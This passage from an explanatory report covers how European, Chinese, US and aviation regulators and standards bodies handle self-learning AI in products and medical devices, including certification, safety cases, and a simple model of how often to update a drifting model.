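In July 2026, the European Union postponed the duties for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as some biometric systems, the duties apply from 2 December 2027. If a maker has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. This gives makers a reason not to change an old design, even when a change would make it safer. The maker of a self-learning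 product would also need to know whether retraining counts as a design change.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), directly addresses safety components whose behaviour is "self-evolving" through machine learning. A learned model that shuts down a damaged factory fan could be such a component if it keeps adapting to the fan. The table compares the main duties under the two laws.

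| Stage | AI Act, high-risk systems | Machinery Regulation, self-evolving safety components |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Assess the system against the Act's requirements. If it will keep learning, limit the risk that biased outputs affect its later inputs. | Include foreseeable changes in behaviour in the risk assessment. Have an outside body assess the component. |
| On a change | Repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, unless the first assessment covered the change. | Repeat the assessment if an unplanned change creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require extra protection. |
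| Afterwards | Monitor the system in use and report serious incidents. | Keep records of safety-related decisions for a year. Make sure that someone can correct the machine at any time. |

The Machinery Regulation also requires a machine's control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, however its behaviour evolves. A maker could meet this requirement with a fixed guard like the boiler's.

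According to CECheck's online guide *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027. Since the July 2026 amendment, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, there are no harmonised standards for AI in machinery yet. A maker that follows a harmonised standard gets a legal presumption that its product complies. Until standards for machinery exist, makers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

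Medical devices in Europe also come under a separate law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that an update may require a new assessment under that law, and that the cost often leads makers to sell static models. The reform would introduce change control plans like the FDA's. These plans would help only with changes the maker can predict when applying, and learning from unexpected data is hard to describe in advance.

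### Regulators that require a fixed model

China's medical regulator is stricter and does not allow devices to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. A maker that retrains a model on new data must apply for approval if performance differs from the last registered version by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise, the maker can manage the change through its own quality system.

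This test can easily miss real differences when samples are small. If a maker tries each version on 200 cases and the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the test will find no significant difference about four times in five. The maker could then treat a much worse model as a minor change. Fibresolve's plan avoids this problem by requiring evidence that the new version is not worse, so a small sample makes approval harder.

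Aviation authorities have also begun with fixed models. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers models that finish learning before approval and leaves learning in operation for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap of the same year separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Retraining a fixed model changes the aircraft's design, so the maker must go through the usual approval process for such changes. The EU's July 2026 amendment also requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components.

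### Standards that go beyond testing

Standards bodies are trying to combine tests with other evidence. ISO/IEC (2025) drafted specification 42119-3 on three methods that complement testing: mathematical proof, simulation, and evaluation, which includes statistical analysis and checks on a model's confidence. The draft recommends applying them from the start of a project until after release and using their results to suggest new tests. It does not prescribe one method for every system. ISO/IEC's listing shows that the final draft went back to its committee in October 2025.

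According to the draft, a test's expected result can also become outdated. Companies have tested self-driving cars mainly among human drivers. As more cars drive themselves, traffic will behave differently, and testers may not know in advance what a car should do.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, requires the maker to build a safety case. This is a structured argument that the product is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, similarly calls for an argument that the AI in a road vehicle is safe.

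For the boiler, the main claim would be that the water never exceeds 80 °C. The proof of the guard supports this claim, and tests of the sensor and burner support the proof's assumptions. The company could fit a second sensor and track how often the two disagree by more than 2 °C. Since the proof allows each sensor an error of at most 1 °C, a larger disagreement means that at least one assumption is false. A safety case makes such links explicit, but it can omit a hazard that nobody thought of, such as a second burner heating the same water.

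Assessors also need to decide how long a certificate should last. Brecker and colleagues point out that European data-protection certificates last three years, with yearly checks, if the system does not change substantially. Because of drift, they argue against any fixed period for AI and say that assessors should monitor the inputs and the environment as well as the system, and set a period for each product.

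They also argue that assessors should find ways to certify self-learning systems rather than exclude them, partly because these systems change in order to improve, so the changes should usually make an assessment more reliable. This is too optimistic for a safety claim, since retraining can improve performance on average while worsening it in rare cases.

### Freezing a model or updating it

Brecker and colleagues write that static products often reach the market when self-learning ones do not, even though static products can also become unsafe over time. They give the example of Instacart, a grocery delivery company that used a model to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. When the pandemic changed people's shopping habits in March 2020, the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%.

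A simple calculation shows how a company might weigh the risk of drift against the risk of a faulty update. Suppose drift adds $a$ complaints a month for every month since the last update, and each update causes $u$ complaints before the company repairs its faults. With an update every $T$ months, the average number of extra complaints a month is

$$\frac{aT}{2}+\frac{u}{T},$$

which is lowest when $T=\sqrt{2u/a}$.

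If $a=2$ and $u=36$, updating every six months is best, with 12 extra complaints a month, compared with 37 for monthly updates and 25.5 for updates every two years. If better checks reduced $u$ to 1, monthly updates would be best, with 2 extra complaints a month. Nightly updates would be best only if each one caused no more than about 1/900 of a complaint on average.

The formula assumes that drift is steady, that an update removes all of it, and that each update is equally risky no matter how often a company updates. Real drift is often uneven, and a small update may cause fewer problems than a large one. But the calculation still shows why cheap, reliable checks matter. They let a company update often enough to keep up with drift without adding many new faults.

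The company could estimate $a$ and $u$ for complaints about cold rooms, which are common. For dangerous failures, both numbers may be too small to measure. It then makes sense to let the model learn only where a fixed guard can prevent serious harm, and to test every new version centrally where no such guard exists. Under this rule, the heating controller could keep learning about comfort, but the heart monitor could not keep changing how it recognises dangerous rhythms.

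### Whether the rules reduce harm

The counts of change control plans show how many makers use them, but not whether the plans make patients safer. Comparing recalls would not yet answer that question. If 6% of devices without plans had a recall, we would expect two or three recalls among 43 similar devices. Even if plans halved the risk, the difference could easily be too small to distinguish from chance. Makers that write plans may also be more careful in general, which would make the plans look more effective than they are.

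Evidence about patients' health is even scarcer. *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports on a study of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Before authorisation, researchers had tested only three of them to see whether they improved patients' health. Without such a baseline, it is hard to tell whether a later update helped or harmed patients.

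Better data may come from monitoring after release. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that draft FDA guidance from 2025 discusses plans for detecting drift in devices already in use. If makers published monitoring results for each version, researchers could compare devices before and after an update. In Europe, the duties for high-risk AI in products do not apply until August 2028, so nobody can yet measure their effect.
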